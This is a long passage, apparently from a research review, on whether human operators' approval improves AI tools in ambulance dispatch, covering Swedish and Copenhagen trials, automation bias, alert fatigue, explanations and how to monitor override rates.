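*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether operators improve on AI advice. The trial, known as MADLAD, ran from 2021 to 2024 in control rooms in Uppsala and, for the last six months, Västmanland. It covered times when more patients were waiting than there were ambulances. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to be low priority, because the control rooms normally hold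 an ambulance back for urgent cases.

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the patients who were waiting for it and pressed a button, and software randomly assigned the decision to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the control group, the software calculated the same scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then decided. Staff were "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch*. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases where distance or conditions at the scene would determine who got the ambulance.

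The researchers judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score, a scale from 0 to 21 based on vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who had the highest score when a crew examined them. Ties also counted as correct, which is one reason choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly 62.5% of the time without the ranking and 68.3% with it. Unaided, they beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points. The ranking added 5.8 points, or roughly one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The unaided rate was low, but nurses had already sorted these patients into the same low-priority group, and it is hard to tell them apart by telephone.

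The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance also fell, from 202 seconds to 96. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. The ranking may have helped dispatchers settle close decisions sooner, or they may have discussed the patients less because the screen already showed one ranked first.

The scores and times do not show whether any patient was better off. The gap in early-warning score between the patients who went first and those who waited was 1.08 points with the ranking and 0.62 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reaching a slightly sicker patient first has some benefit, but nobody has measured how much.

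### When the Swedish operators overrode the ranking

Dispatchers who could see the ranking followed it 80.9% of the time, but those who could not see it sent the ambulance to the same patient 54.0% of the time. The ranking therefore changed the choice in roughly 27 situations out of 100, far fewer than the compliance rate alone suggests.

Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had always followed the ranking, they would have been right 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%. Overrides therefore lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Dispatchers overrode only 19.1% of the rankings they saw, so in those cases the ranking must have been right about 20 points more often than the dispatcher (3.9/0.191). This is the best evidence so far that operators with the final say can introduce more errors than they stop. Operators alone did worst, operators with advice did better, and the advice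 on its own would have done best, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Supporters of prior approval can reasonably object that the comparison is post hoc and rests on only about 126 overrides. They can also point out that patients who had to wait were examined later, sometimes by hours, and may have got worse in the meantime. A patient the dispatcher passed over could therefore end up with the higher score even if her choice was reasonable at the time. This problem affects both groups in the main comparison, so it should largely cancel out there, but it makes dispatchers' overrides look worse.

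The measure may also be biased towards the model. Spangler and colleagues chose the early-warning score partly because they had not trained the model to predict it. But they weighted the model's four predictions, which include hospital admission and abnormal findings by the crew, so that the combined result would behave like that score. The model tended to give patients with fever or breathing difficulty higher priority than dispatchers did, and temperature and breathing both count towards the score. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to someone in severe pain might have had a good reason that the score does not reflect.

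The colours that showed the model's confidence made almost no difference to what dispatchers did. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of high-confidence rankings and 80.3% of low-confidence ones. But the ranking was right 78.5% of the time when the model's confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, so dispatchers would have done better to save their overrides for rankings marked orange. This weakens the earlier suggestion that showing confidence would help operators judge the Copenhagen alerts. A percentage might work better than a colour, and so might training that showed dispatchers how often rankings of each colour had been right, but neither trial tested these.

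Spangler and colleagues also used the model's confidence levels to estimate what would have happened if the ranking had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers had decided the rest as they actually did. This combination would have scored 71.8%, almost the same as following the ranking every time. Nearly all the loss from overrides therefore came from cases where the model was confident. This supports letting software act alone above a confidence threshold and leaving the uncertain cases to dispatchers, at least for low-priority patients and on this measure.

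### How firm the Swedish result is

The main result is borderline. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the ranking (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect; p = 0.047). Some patients' vital signs were missing, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates that depend partly on random numbers. They found that changing the random-number generator's starting point could change whether the result was statistically significant. The ranking probably helped a little, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

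Spangler and colleagues also stopped the trial early, at 1,245 of a planned 1,500 situations, because it had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping a trial because the results look good exaggerates the effect. Stopping for a thesis deadline is much less likely to do so, and the team wrote the code for the main analysis before extracting the outcomes. The early stop mostly made the estimate less precise. The result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that another 255 situations could easily have moved it to either side.

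A more awkward problem is that some dispatchers seem to have tried again when they didn't get the ranking in the draw. The researchers had expected this, and the software kept the same assignment if somebody resubmitted the same patients, but adding another patient produced a new draw. The team excluded 350 comparisons because a dispatcher made another comparison involving the same patients before any ambulance had gone out. Of these, 200 had first been assigned to the control group, compared with about 175 expected from a fair draw. After these exclusions, and others where patients withdrew on learning of the trial, 660 situations remained with the ranking and 585 without.

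This could bias the result in either direction. If dispatchers tried again mainly when a choice was hard, the exclusions removed hard cases from the control group, which made unaided dispatchers look better than they were and hid some of the benefit. If they tried again for some other reason, the bias could be in the opposite direction. The patients' age and sex were similar in both groups, but this is only weak evidence that the choices were equally hard. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high and that of the Copenhagen trial as "some concerns".

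The repeated attempts suggest that some dispatchers wanted the advice. In Copenhagen, by contrast, Blomberg and colleagues concluded that operators did not comply with the alerts and that they should have trained the operators better. The Copenhagen tool interrupted a call and was usually wrong, whereas the Swedish tool answered a question the dispatcher had just asked and was usually right. Compliance in Sweden showed no clear change over the years, so the dispatchers' interest was probably not just due to novelty.

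### The other studies and newer AI

The remaining 16 studies in Lee and colleagues' review do little to settle whether approval helps, because none randomised operators to work with or without AI on real calls. Eleven studies tested a new model only on past records, and the reviewers rated all 11 at high risk of bias. None of the 11 checked whether the model's confidence estimates were accurate, which a control room would need to know before letting software act alone above a confidence threshold.

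These studies had mixed results when they compared a model with operators. In Taiwan, a model for spotting severe road injuries was right 75.0% of the time, and dispatchers were right 76.8% of the time. In Singapore, a model that sorted patients into three levels of urgency was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It overrated the urgency of fewer patients than the specialists did, but underrated slightly more (8.1% compared with 6.7%). If it acted alone, that model would free up ambulances but put the patients it underrated at some risk.

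Both trials tested older kinds of AI. Copenhagen's detector dates from 2018 or before. The Swedish model combined many small decision trees and had no access to the call audio. Most of its 2,367 inputs were answers to scripted questions or single words and word pairs from the operators' notes. Two other studies in the review used large language models, but tested them on written scenarios and simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o mini's choice of the most urgent of four requests matched the paramedics' choice 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o mini.

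The trials are therefore a better guide to how operators behave than to what AI can now do. Even the findings about operators may depend on how accurate the tool is. If a detector kept Copenhagen's sensitivity but raised its specificity to 99.9%, about 85% of its alerts would be correct instead of 17.8%. Operators would have much more reason to act on the alerts, but they might also stop checking them.

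Another trial of cardiac-arrest alerts may add to the evidence. In 2022, Australia's Heart Foundation described a randomised trial in which Karen Smith's team would show AI alerts to call-takers in Victoria, who had historically missed more than 20% of arrests. This trial too would compare advice with no advice. Lee and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, list no results from it.

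### A trial of approval itself

To find out whether approval helps, researchers would have to give every operator the same AI and vary what happens when an alert appears. In one group, an ambulance would leave only after an operator accepted the alert. In the other, it would leave immediately, and an operator could recall it. Researchers would have to include the false alerts that Copenhagen's main result left out, because half of the dispute is about the harm they do. They would also have to follow the patients who were already waiting for the ambulances sent in response to alerts.

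A trial of approval should measure survival as its main outcome, as the recent Danish trial HeartRunner shows. It randomised emergency calls about suspected cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen region, and for half of them it alerted volunteers who lived or worked nearby. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 2,060 suspected arrests. Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerting them raised the share of patients who received CPR from a bystander from 75% to 86%, and the share whom a bystander treated with a defibrillator from 6% to 14%. Yet 13% of patients survived for 30 days when volunteers were alerted, and 14% when they were not. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial and also worked on the Copenhagen detector, thinks survival did not improve because ambulances there arrive in about seven minutes. A trial of approval that measured only how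 fast operators recognised arrests could report success even if no more patients survived.

HeartRunner also shows that a control room can randomise real emergencies and follow the patients. However, a trial would need about 5,000 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 14% to 16%. Copenhagen has roughly 1,100 a year, and its detector would flag about 950 of them, so a trial there alone would take more than ten years. Several control rooms would have to take part, preferably including some where ambulances take longer to arrive.

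Starting with volunteers could be safer than starting with ambulances, because a false alert would not take a crew away from anyone else. In the Copenhagen region, call-takers have to activate the volunteer system by hand, which is a form of prior approval. *Underutilized Potential of a Nationwide Community First Responder System* (Shahriari, Kjærulf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may lead to under-use. Staff have since made the activation button easier to reach, according to ScienceNews' *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, but Folke thinks activating volunteers may not be appropriate for every cardiac arrest, because of conditions at the scene. A trial could alert volunteers automatically in half of cases and let the call-taker cancel. Sweden might be a suitable place for it, since its emergency-call operator, SOS Alarm, has already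 automated some manual dispatch steps (Fredman and Byrsell, *From manual routines to life-saving automation*).

For low-priority patients, the Swedish trial would need only a small change. The top-ranked patient would get the next ambulance unless the dispatcher stepped in, while dispatchers in the control group would see the ranking and decide, as they do now. Such a trial could also recruit faster. Over the study period, 12,650 otherwise eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients into the trial.

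Any of these trials should probably randomise whole shifts instead of single calls. An operator who knows that ambulances leave automatically may listen differently throughout the shift, and sending a crew to one call affects patients on others. Randomising by shift requires more patients, because calls within a shift resemble one another. The researchers should also publish each control room's results separately because, on the organisational view, approval might save lives in a well-staffed room but lead to deaths in one where nobody has time to look at the screen.

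## Whether an operator can judge an output in the time available

Prior approval is useful only if the operator judges the output, and a call-taker may have about ten seconds to do so while a frightened caller is talking to her. To judge it, she needs some information about whether the output is right, and her decision has to depend on that information. If she would have pressed the same button whatever the caller said, she was acting out of habit and not judging the output.

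Automation bias can make an operator accept a wrong output out of habit. She may also ignore a correct one because of alert fatigue, having seen so many false alerts that she no longer pays attention to new ones.

### Why both habits are tempting

Operators fall into the habit of accepting or ignoring every output because doing so is usually right. If 95% of a tool's outputs are correct, an operator who accepts them all unread is right 95% of the time, and checking would find an error in only one output in 20. If fewer than one alert in five is correct, as in Copenhagen, an operator who ignores them all is right more than four times in five. Making a tool more accurate therefore replaces the temptation to ignore its outputs with the temptation to accept them unread.

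The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated chemical plant with 80 possible alarms. Participants whose screens did not rank the alarms by urgency reacted more slowly and chose by trial and error which alarm to deal with. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none did. Alarms evidently take up attention even when people know they should ignore them. Copenhagen's detector raised few alerts, however, so operators there probably ignored them because most were false, not because there were too many.

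A heavy workload can encourage operators either to follow a tool or to ignore it, depending on which is quicker. In Copenhagen, ignoring an alert took no time, while acting on it meant asking the caller about breathing again. In Sweden, a dispatcher could send the ambulance to the patient the software had ranked first, while overriding the ranking probably meant more discussion. This may partly explain why the Danes tended to disregard their tool and the Swedes tended to follow theirs, though the tools also differed greatly in accuracy.

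Both failures can occur in the same workplace, according to *MDEF-AI* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate clinical AI. A control room therefore can't assume that its operators only ignore correct alerts or only act on false ones. Telling them to take alerts more seriously may lead them to act on more of the correct alerts but also to make more needless dispatches.

### What automation leaves for people to do

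In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, including taking over when the system fails. Operators therefore get the hardest cases but less practice on the ordinary ones, which used to build their skill. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes a decision because it is faster than a person and can use more information, nobody can check its reasoning in real time, and the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

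If software handled every call in which the caller plainly said the patient was not breathing, operators would hear mostly about snoring, gasping and "funny noises". They would no longer hear the clear cases that help them recognise the unclear ones.

Ten seconds may be enough for an operator to judge an alert, but not a ranking of patients. She can't repeat the calculations of a detector that updates its estimate every second, but she can check its alert by asking the caller whether the patient's chest is moving. A dispatcher choosing between two low-priority patients has no similar test and may not learn who was sicker until a crew has examined both.

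There is little direct evidence that AI erodes skill in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that studies seldom raised the loss of skill and had not tracked it systematically over time. Bainbridge's argument is plausible enough that a control room should plan for skill loss, but nobody knows how quickly a call-taker's skill would fade.

### Experiments on advice under time pressure

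Time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with members of the public, who chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Timed puzzles had an on-screen clock and a recommended limit of 60 seconds.

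In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked both with and without the clock. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations for which the participant gave the same answer as the AI.

| When the advice appeared | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 48 | 39 |
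| After the participant's own answer | 37% | 42% | 65 | 56 |

The increase from 51% to 56% could have been due to chance. But people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 participants had a clock either throughout or not at all. This time, the clock significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle (p = 0.008).

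These percentages probably overstate how often people followed bad advice unchecked, because the puzzles were hard and some participants would have reached the same inferior answer unaided. Following the advice was also a fairly sensible way to save time. Under time pressure, people who saw it immediately were faster than those who answered before seeing it, and about as accurate. The carry-over may matter more for control rooms, because if operators behave similarly, they may keep accepting outputs too quickly after a busy spell ends.

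Wrong AI outputs can mislead specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had a time limit on half of the images. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a particular genetic test.

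Under time pressure, these switches were no more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled the experts more than 7% of the time. But no expert repeated the task without AI, and some would have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look anyway.

Wrong advice sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from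 79.7% to 19.8%. A radiologist can look at the image again, whereas a call-taker usually has to rely on her memory of what the caller said.

Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, and the more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), a study of ten clinicians predicting which patients would need to stay in hospital, found that those with more years of experience followed the AI more often. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but those running a control room should not assume that experience will protect senior staff.

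None of these experiments involved emergency operators. They make it likely that a hurried operator will check less, but they don't show whether ten seconds is enough. An alien puzzle takes most of a minute to work out, while a caller can often answer a question about breathing in a few words.

### What dispatch staff and ambulance crews expect

The study of the Welsh critical-care desk comes much closer to the real setting, although it did not test an AI tool. Wilson and colleagues spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work and recorded 22 hours of it in detail. They divide the work of the pair at the desk into three decisions. The pair first decide whether to open a call, which appears as a single line on a list, then whether to find out more by listening in or contacting the scene, and finally whether to send a team. The pair open more than half of all calls but investigate fewer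 than 2% in full detail.

Staff were reluctant to let software suggest where to send a team. They thought human oversight of such a suggestion would be meaningful only if the person overseeing it had been able to review what the caller or crew had reported. They also doubted that software would notice what they notice. For example, a clinician who hears a baby crying on a call about a choking child immediately asks whether that baby is the patient, because a child who can cry can breathe.

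They also compared software with a colleague, who can explain a suggestion and answer a challenge in a few words. They expected an algorithm's explanations to be long and hard to question. They may have underestimated current language models, but even a good conversation with one would take attention away from the call.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that AI would be most useful for the first decision, whether to open a call. The information is already in one system, and a clinician can test a suggestion by opening the call and reading it. A wrong suggestion usually wastes only a few seconds, and the ordinary ambulance service deals with every call anyway. This is sensible, but it would leave one serious risk. The list can hold 250 calls, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Staff who got used to opening the highlighted calls might stop scanning the others. If the software then missed a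 patient, they would have no output to judge.

Of the 25 ambulance clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed, 15 feared that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention, and four thought using it could take too long, especially if they had to check its answers elsewhere. Nine worried about over-reliance and fading skills, particularly among newer staff. Almost half of the interviewees were themselves basic-level technicians, with an average of 2.4 years' experience.

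Hou and colleagues propose that AI should interrupt least when the patient is sickest. During a cardiac arrest it would only collect data, while on minor cases it could make suggestions. This suits a paramedic who already knows what is wrong and is treating the patient, but the same rule would make a cardiac-arrest detector useless to a call-taker, who needs the interruption because she may not yet know that the patient's heart has stopped.

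### Whether explanations would help

The best-known dispute about how to help operators judge an output concerns the Copenhagen alert, which appeared without an explanation. Amann and colleagues compare two ways of developing the tool. In one, its alerts remain unexplained, and operators trust them because trials have shown that the tool works. Amann and colleagues point out that this plan is circular, because a trial will show little benefit unless operators act on the alerts, but operators have no good reason to act on them until a trial has shown a benefit.

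Software can highlight the words that most influenced a prediction. One method, called LIME, makes small changes to the transcript and measures how the prediction changes to estimate which words mattered. An operator might then notice that she had dismissed the phrase "making a funny noise" a minute earlier. Or she might see that the alert rested on words she considered irrelevant, and reject it with more confidence.

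Critics reply that such an explanation is only an approximation and may not reflect what the model used. Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because people may mistake a statistical association for a cause or miss an error because they are absorbed in the explanation. The critics would prefer thorough testing to a plausible explanation of each alert.

Amann and colleagues favour explanations that are sound and quick to read, but oppose a law requiring them for every tool. They use the German Data Ethics Commission's distinction between decisions that an algorithm informs, decisions in which it leaves a person little room to choose, and decisions it makes alone. They put the Copenhagen tool, which does not explain its alerts, in the second group. This seems to overstate the tool's influence, because operators often disregarded its alerts and could check one by asking the caller about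 breathing.

Nobody knows whether explanations would have changed the operators' behaviour. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no study has investigated why they disregarded the alerts. Poor training or the number of false alerts may have mattered as much as the lack of explanations. In another study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much even when its explained predictions were wrong. *MDEF-AI* cites systematic reviews showing that explanations do not consistently improve decisions.

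An explanation seems most likely to help if it directs the operator to something she can check immediately. Highlighting the phrase "funny noise" gives her a reason to ask what the breathing sounds like. A chart of how much each of 20 words contributed to the prediction would give her more to read and no obvious question to ask.

### Confidence displays and training

Coloured markings showing the AI's confidence made almost no difference to what dispatchers did in the Swedish trial, although this information ought to help operators decide which outputs to check. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two other studies. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved participants' diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was high. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations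 helped experts but not non-experts. A high confidence figure may discourage people from checking, which is dangerous when the output is wrong.

Even less evidence supports general training about AI. In the same review, educational sessions did not change people's trust in AI, and knowing more about AI either had no effect on decision quality or made it worse. Clinicians did trust a tool more when they learned how well it performed. More trust might help where operators ignore a good tool, but could do harm where they already accept too many of its outputs.

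A simple warning also has a limited effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without AI misclassified 4% of those samples. People with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned about possible AI errors, so the warning did little to stop them following wrong advice. It seemed more useful in a second phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias. Those who had been warned misclassified 15% of the same type of sample, compared with 24% for those who had not, so a warning may help people unlearn an AI's mistakes.

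It might work better for operators to practice on recordings of their control room's own calls and then hear what the crew found, because they would learn which kinds of output tend to be wrong. None of these studies tested this.

Stronger evidence supports asking people to answer before they see the advice. In the second alien experiment, participants under time pressure overrelied on the advice less if they answered first (p = 0.04). In the first experiment, answering first added 17 seconds per puzzle, with or without time pressure. A dispatcher ranking low-priority patients probably has that much time.

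### A second reviewer, or fewer alerts

A second person can help. Wilson and colleagues found that staff at the Welsh desk work in pairs, so somebody is usually watching the list of calls. But when both are busy with cases, nobody looks at it for anything from a few minutes to more than half an hour. Unless the control room keeps a second reviewer free of other work, they are most likely to be unavailable when the first is too busy to check properly.

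A second check also has to be independent, as the Hawaii case showed. In Copenhagen, according to Hildt, the operators and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. An AI that listens to the same conversation therefore adds less than an independent opinion would. The Welsh study supports having two people watch a list, but it does not show that a second person makes better decisions about AI alerts.

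Some practical evidence supports cutting the number of alerts. In the simulated chemical plant, participants responded faster when the screen ranked the alarms. The Welsh service once let call-takers flag calls that might need a critical-care team, but they flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, so the service removed the feature. Staff would probably tire just as quickly of AI flags that were as unreliable as the call-takers'.

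A higher alert threshold also removes some correct alerts. Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 patients whom operators would otherwise have missed, and operators act on half of those alerts, so 50 patients benefit. If a higher threshold leaves only 80 correct alerts, operators must act on at least 62.5% of them to help as many patients. Making the tool more accurate avoids this trade-off.

### Do operators reject the right outputs?

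Compliance figures cannot show whether operators are judging outputs. An operator who accepts 80% of outputs might be rejecting exactly the 20% that are wrong, or rejecting 20% at random. A more useful measure compares w, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, with r, the share of correct outputs she rejects. If w and r are equal, her approval is no better than a random filter. The further w rises above r, the better she is at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

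Some medical studies measure responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found that doctors with at least 11 years' experience were better than medical students at both resisting wrong advice about ear infections and accepting correct advice, so resisting wrong advice need not mean distrusting all advice.

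But an operator can reject a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones and still do harm, because correct outputs may be much more common. The Swedish ranking was right about 72% of the time. If we treat every situation as a choice between two patients and ignore ties, the trial's results imply that dispatchers rejected about 27% of the wrong rankings and 16% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the rejection rate for wrong rankings was only about 1.7 times the rate for right ones, and it would have had to be about 2.6 times that rate for the overrides to correct as many decisions as they made worse.

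The value of having operators approve alerts also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Copenhagen, operators failed to recognise about 7% of the cardiac arrests for which they had an alert on the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that rejecting a correct alert does 20 times as much harm as acting on a false one. At the detector's false-alert rate, operators would then have to reject at least 30% of the false alerts for requiring their approval to do more good than harm, before counting the delay.

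An operator who never looked at the alerts would still appear to reject mostly false ones, because she can recognise many cardiac arrests herself. Researchers therefore need to compare her with operators who take similar calls without seeing the alert. The Copenhagen trial may already have the data, since its software randomly showed or hid false alerts as well as true ones. If operators sent more needless emergency responses when false alerts were shown than when they were hidden, some were following alerts they should have rejected.

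Researchers could then repeat the comparison for quiet and busy periods. If operators told correct alerts from false ones well when the room was quiet but barely at all when it was busy, lack of time would be the likely cause. Managers would also know roughly how busy the room could get before operators began approving alerts they couldn't properly judge.

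## How oversight is monitored once a system is in use

The three views also disagree about whether an organisation can tell that its oversight has stopped working. A manager reading reports can't easily tell operators who check every output of a very good tool from operators who accept everything unread, because both groups produce many acceptances and few complaints. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out which outputs were right, then compare how operators treated the right and wrong ones.

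Monitoring a system in use requires a routine. The software logs each output, staff match it to what happened to the patient, reviewers look for changes, and managers decide whether to retrain the tool, switch it off or change how operators work with it.

### What the log needs to contain

Lee and colleagues want control rooms to document outputs, overrides and final decisions. Reviewers also need to know which version of the model was running, what threshold applied, when the output reached the screen and how busy the room was. Without the version, for example, they may not be able to tell whether a change in the records came from the operators or the software.

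The log must also cover calls on which no alert appeared, because these include calls about patients the tool missed. The software should store a score for every call and mark any call it failed to process. In the Copenhagen trial, a quarter of calls went unprocessed because the servers were too small. A log of alerts alone would not distinguish those calls from ones on which the detector found no sign of cardiac arrest.

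*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes how an operator's own suspicion can help trigger an alert. An operator who suspects a cardiac arrest starts asking about it, and the conversation may then sound enough like an arrest to set off the alert. The alert seems to confirm her judgment, but it partly results from it. If the log contains only the alert and her decision, reviewers will count this as a case of an operator following good advice. They need to know when she first acted on her own suspicion, and may have to listen to the recording to find out.

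In the Copenhagen trial, auditors listened to recordings of all the included calls and completed a 21-question form on each, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah. If each review took 15 minutes, a control room with a dozen alerts a day would need about three hours a day to review them all this way. A quicker routine would be to listen to every call on which an operator overrode an alert, plus random samples of accepted alerts and of calls with no alert.

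### Matching outputs to patients

Whether an alert counts as correct depends partly on the rule used to judge it. An English study of call handlers, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, counted a call as a correctly recognised arrest only if the patient's heart had stopped before the crew arrived. If it stopped afterwards, the call counted as a false positive. This rule is sensible for testing whether call handlers recognise an arrest that is under way, but it would count an alert as wrong even if it sent a crew to a dying patient just in time. Copenhagen's detector sometimes raised an alert for a patient who had no symptoms during the call but was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. Two control rooms with the same tool could therefore report different predictive values if they used different rules, and a control room could improve its figures by changing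 its rule.

The outcome records have gaps too. Copenhagen used a national register of cases in which a bystander or an ambulance crew attempted resuscitation. A patient might never appear in it if nobody recognised the cardiac arrest and the crew arrived too late to help. In Sweden, Spangler and colleagues found that each vital sign was missing from the ambulance records of 11% to 14% of patients. Adding hospital records cut this to between 4% and 5%, which shows how much control rooms gain from access to them.

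Overrides can leave the worst gaps in the monitoring data. If an operator overrides an alert and sends nobody, no crew can discover that she was wrong, so her decision looks right by default. The control room needs hospital and death records for these patients, and should check whether anyone called again about them within a day or two.

Operators need the results as much as reviewers do. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* found that Copenhagen's ambulance crews had no structured way to give dispatchers feedback. Each of the service's roughly 65 dispatchers encountered only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. With so few cases, an operator who never hears the outcome has little chance of learning which alerts to trust.

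### Why an override rate says little

An override count, like a compliance figure, does not show whether operators are overriding the tool when it is wrong. Suppose two control rooms use the same ranking tool for 1,000 decisions, each a choice between two patients. The tool is right 800 times, and operators in both rooms override it 200 times. The count would be the same even if one room overrode all 200 wrong outputs and the other overrode 200 correct ones.

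| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 200 | 150 (75%) | 40 (20%) |
| Right outputs overridden, of 800 | 50 (6%) | 160 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions, of 1,000 | 900 | 680 |

Following the tool every time would give 800 correct decisions. Room A's operators raise that to 900, while Room B's operators, whose overrides are no better than chance, lower it to 680. A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 20% to 5%, the tool may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking.

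Comparing the two kinds of override takes a lot of data. Under the simplifying assumptions used earlier, dispatchers in the Swedish trial rejected roughly 27% of wrong rankings and 16% of right ones. A control room would need about 520 decisions with the ranking on screen to have an 80% chance of showing that a difference of this size was not luck. The trial included 1,245 decisions in 46 months, so collecting 520 would have taken about a year and a half even if dispatchers had seen the ranking every time.

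The measure is not a fair way to judge individual dispatchers, because each one handles too few flagged arrests. In the Copenhagen trial, the detector flagged about 11 cardiac arrests a year for each dispatcher. If dispatchers miss 7% of these, the average dispatcher misses less than one a year, and someone who misses two may just be unlucky. The researchers did not compare dispatchers, partly because they did not want to risk losing the dispatchers' cooperation. This was probably wise, but it means nobody knows whether a few dispatchers accounted for most of the missed alerts.

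### How long a failure can stay hidden

Suppose a control room knows from long experience that its detector has a sensitivity of 85%, and wants to notice if this falls to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false signal, in either direction, when nothing has changed. It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cardiac arrests it needs is

n = [1.96√(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84√(0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 113,

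where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The detector that Blomberg and colleagues tested processed 1,110 cardiac arrests in 16 months, or about 16 a week. At that rate, it takes about seven weeks to accumulate 113 arrests. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 16 months. The same method gives the waiting times for other failures.

| What goes wrong | Cases needed | At Copenhagen's volume | At a tenth of it |
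|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% | 113 arrests | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| Detector's sensitivity falls from 85% to 80% | 430 arrests | 6 months | 5 years |
| Operators recognise 88% of flagged arrests instead of 93% | 240 flagged arrests | 4 months | 3 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% for a group with 5% of arrests | 113 arrests in that group | Nearly 3 years | 27 years |

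Over 113 cardiac arrests, the weakened detector misses about 11 more than it used to, whatever the size of the control room. The risk to each patient is therefore no higher in a small control room, but its managers may believe for more than a year that the detector is working normally.

These waiting times are optimistic in assuming that the baseline is known exactly. A control room that had to compare its own records from before and after the change would need about 250 cardiac arrests in each period. At a tenth of Copenhagen's volume, each period would have to last three years.

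Checking more often also raises the risk of false alarms. In about one year in six, a room that ran the seven-week test repeatedly would wrongly conclude that sensitivity had fallen. Charts that update after every case can reveal a large fall sooner, but setting them to react faster also produces more false alarms.

### What a small control room can do instead

Pooling records with other rooms shortens the wait, but it can hide a failure in a single room. If sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points in one of ten rooms with equal caseloads, the pooled figure falls by only one point.

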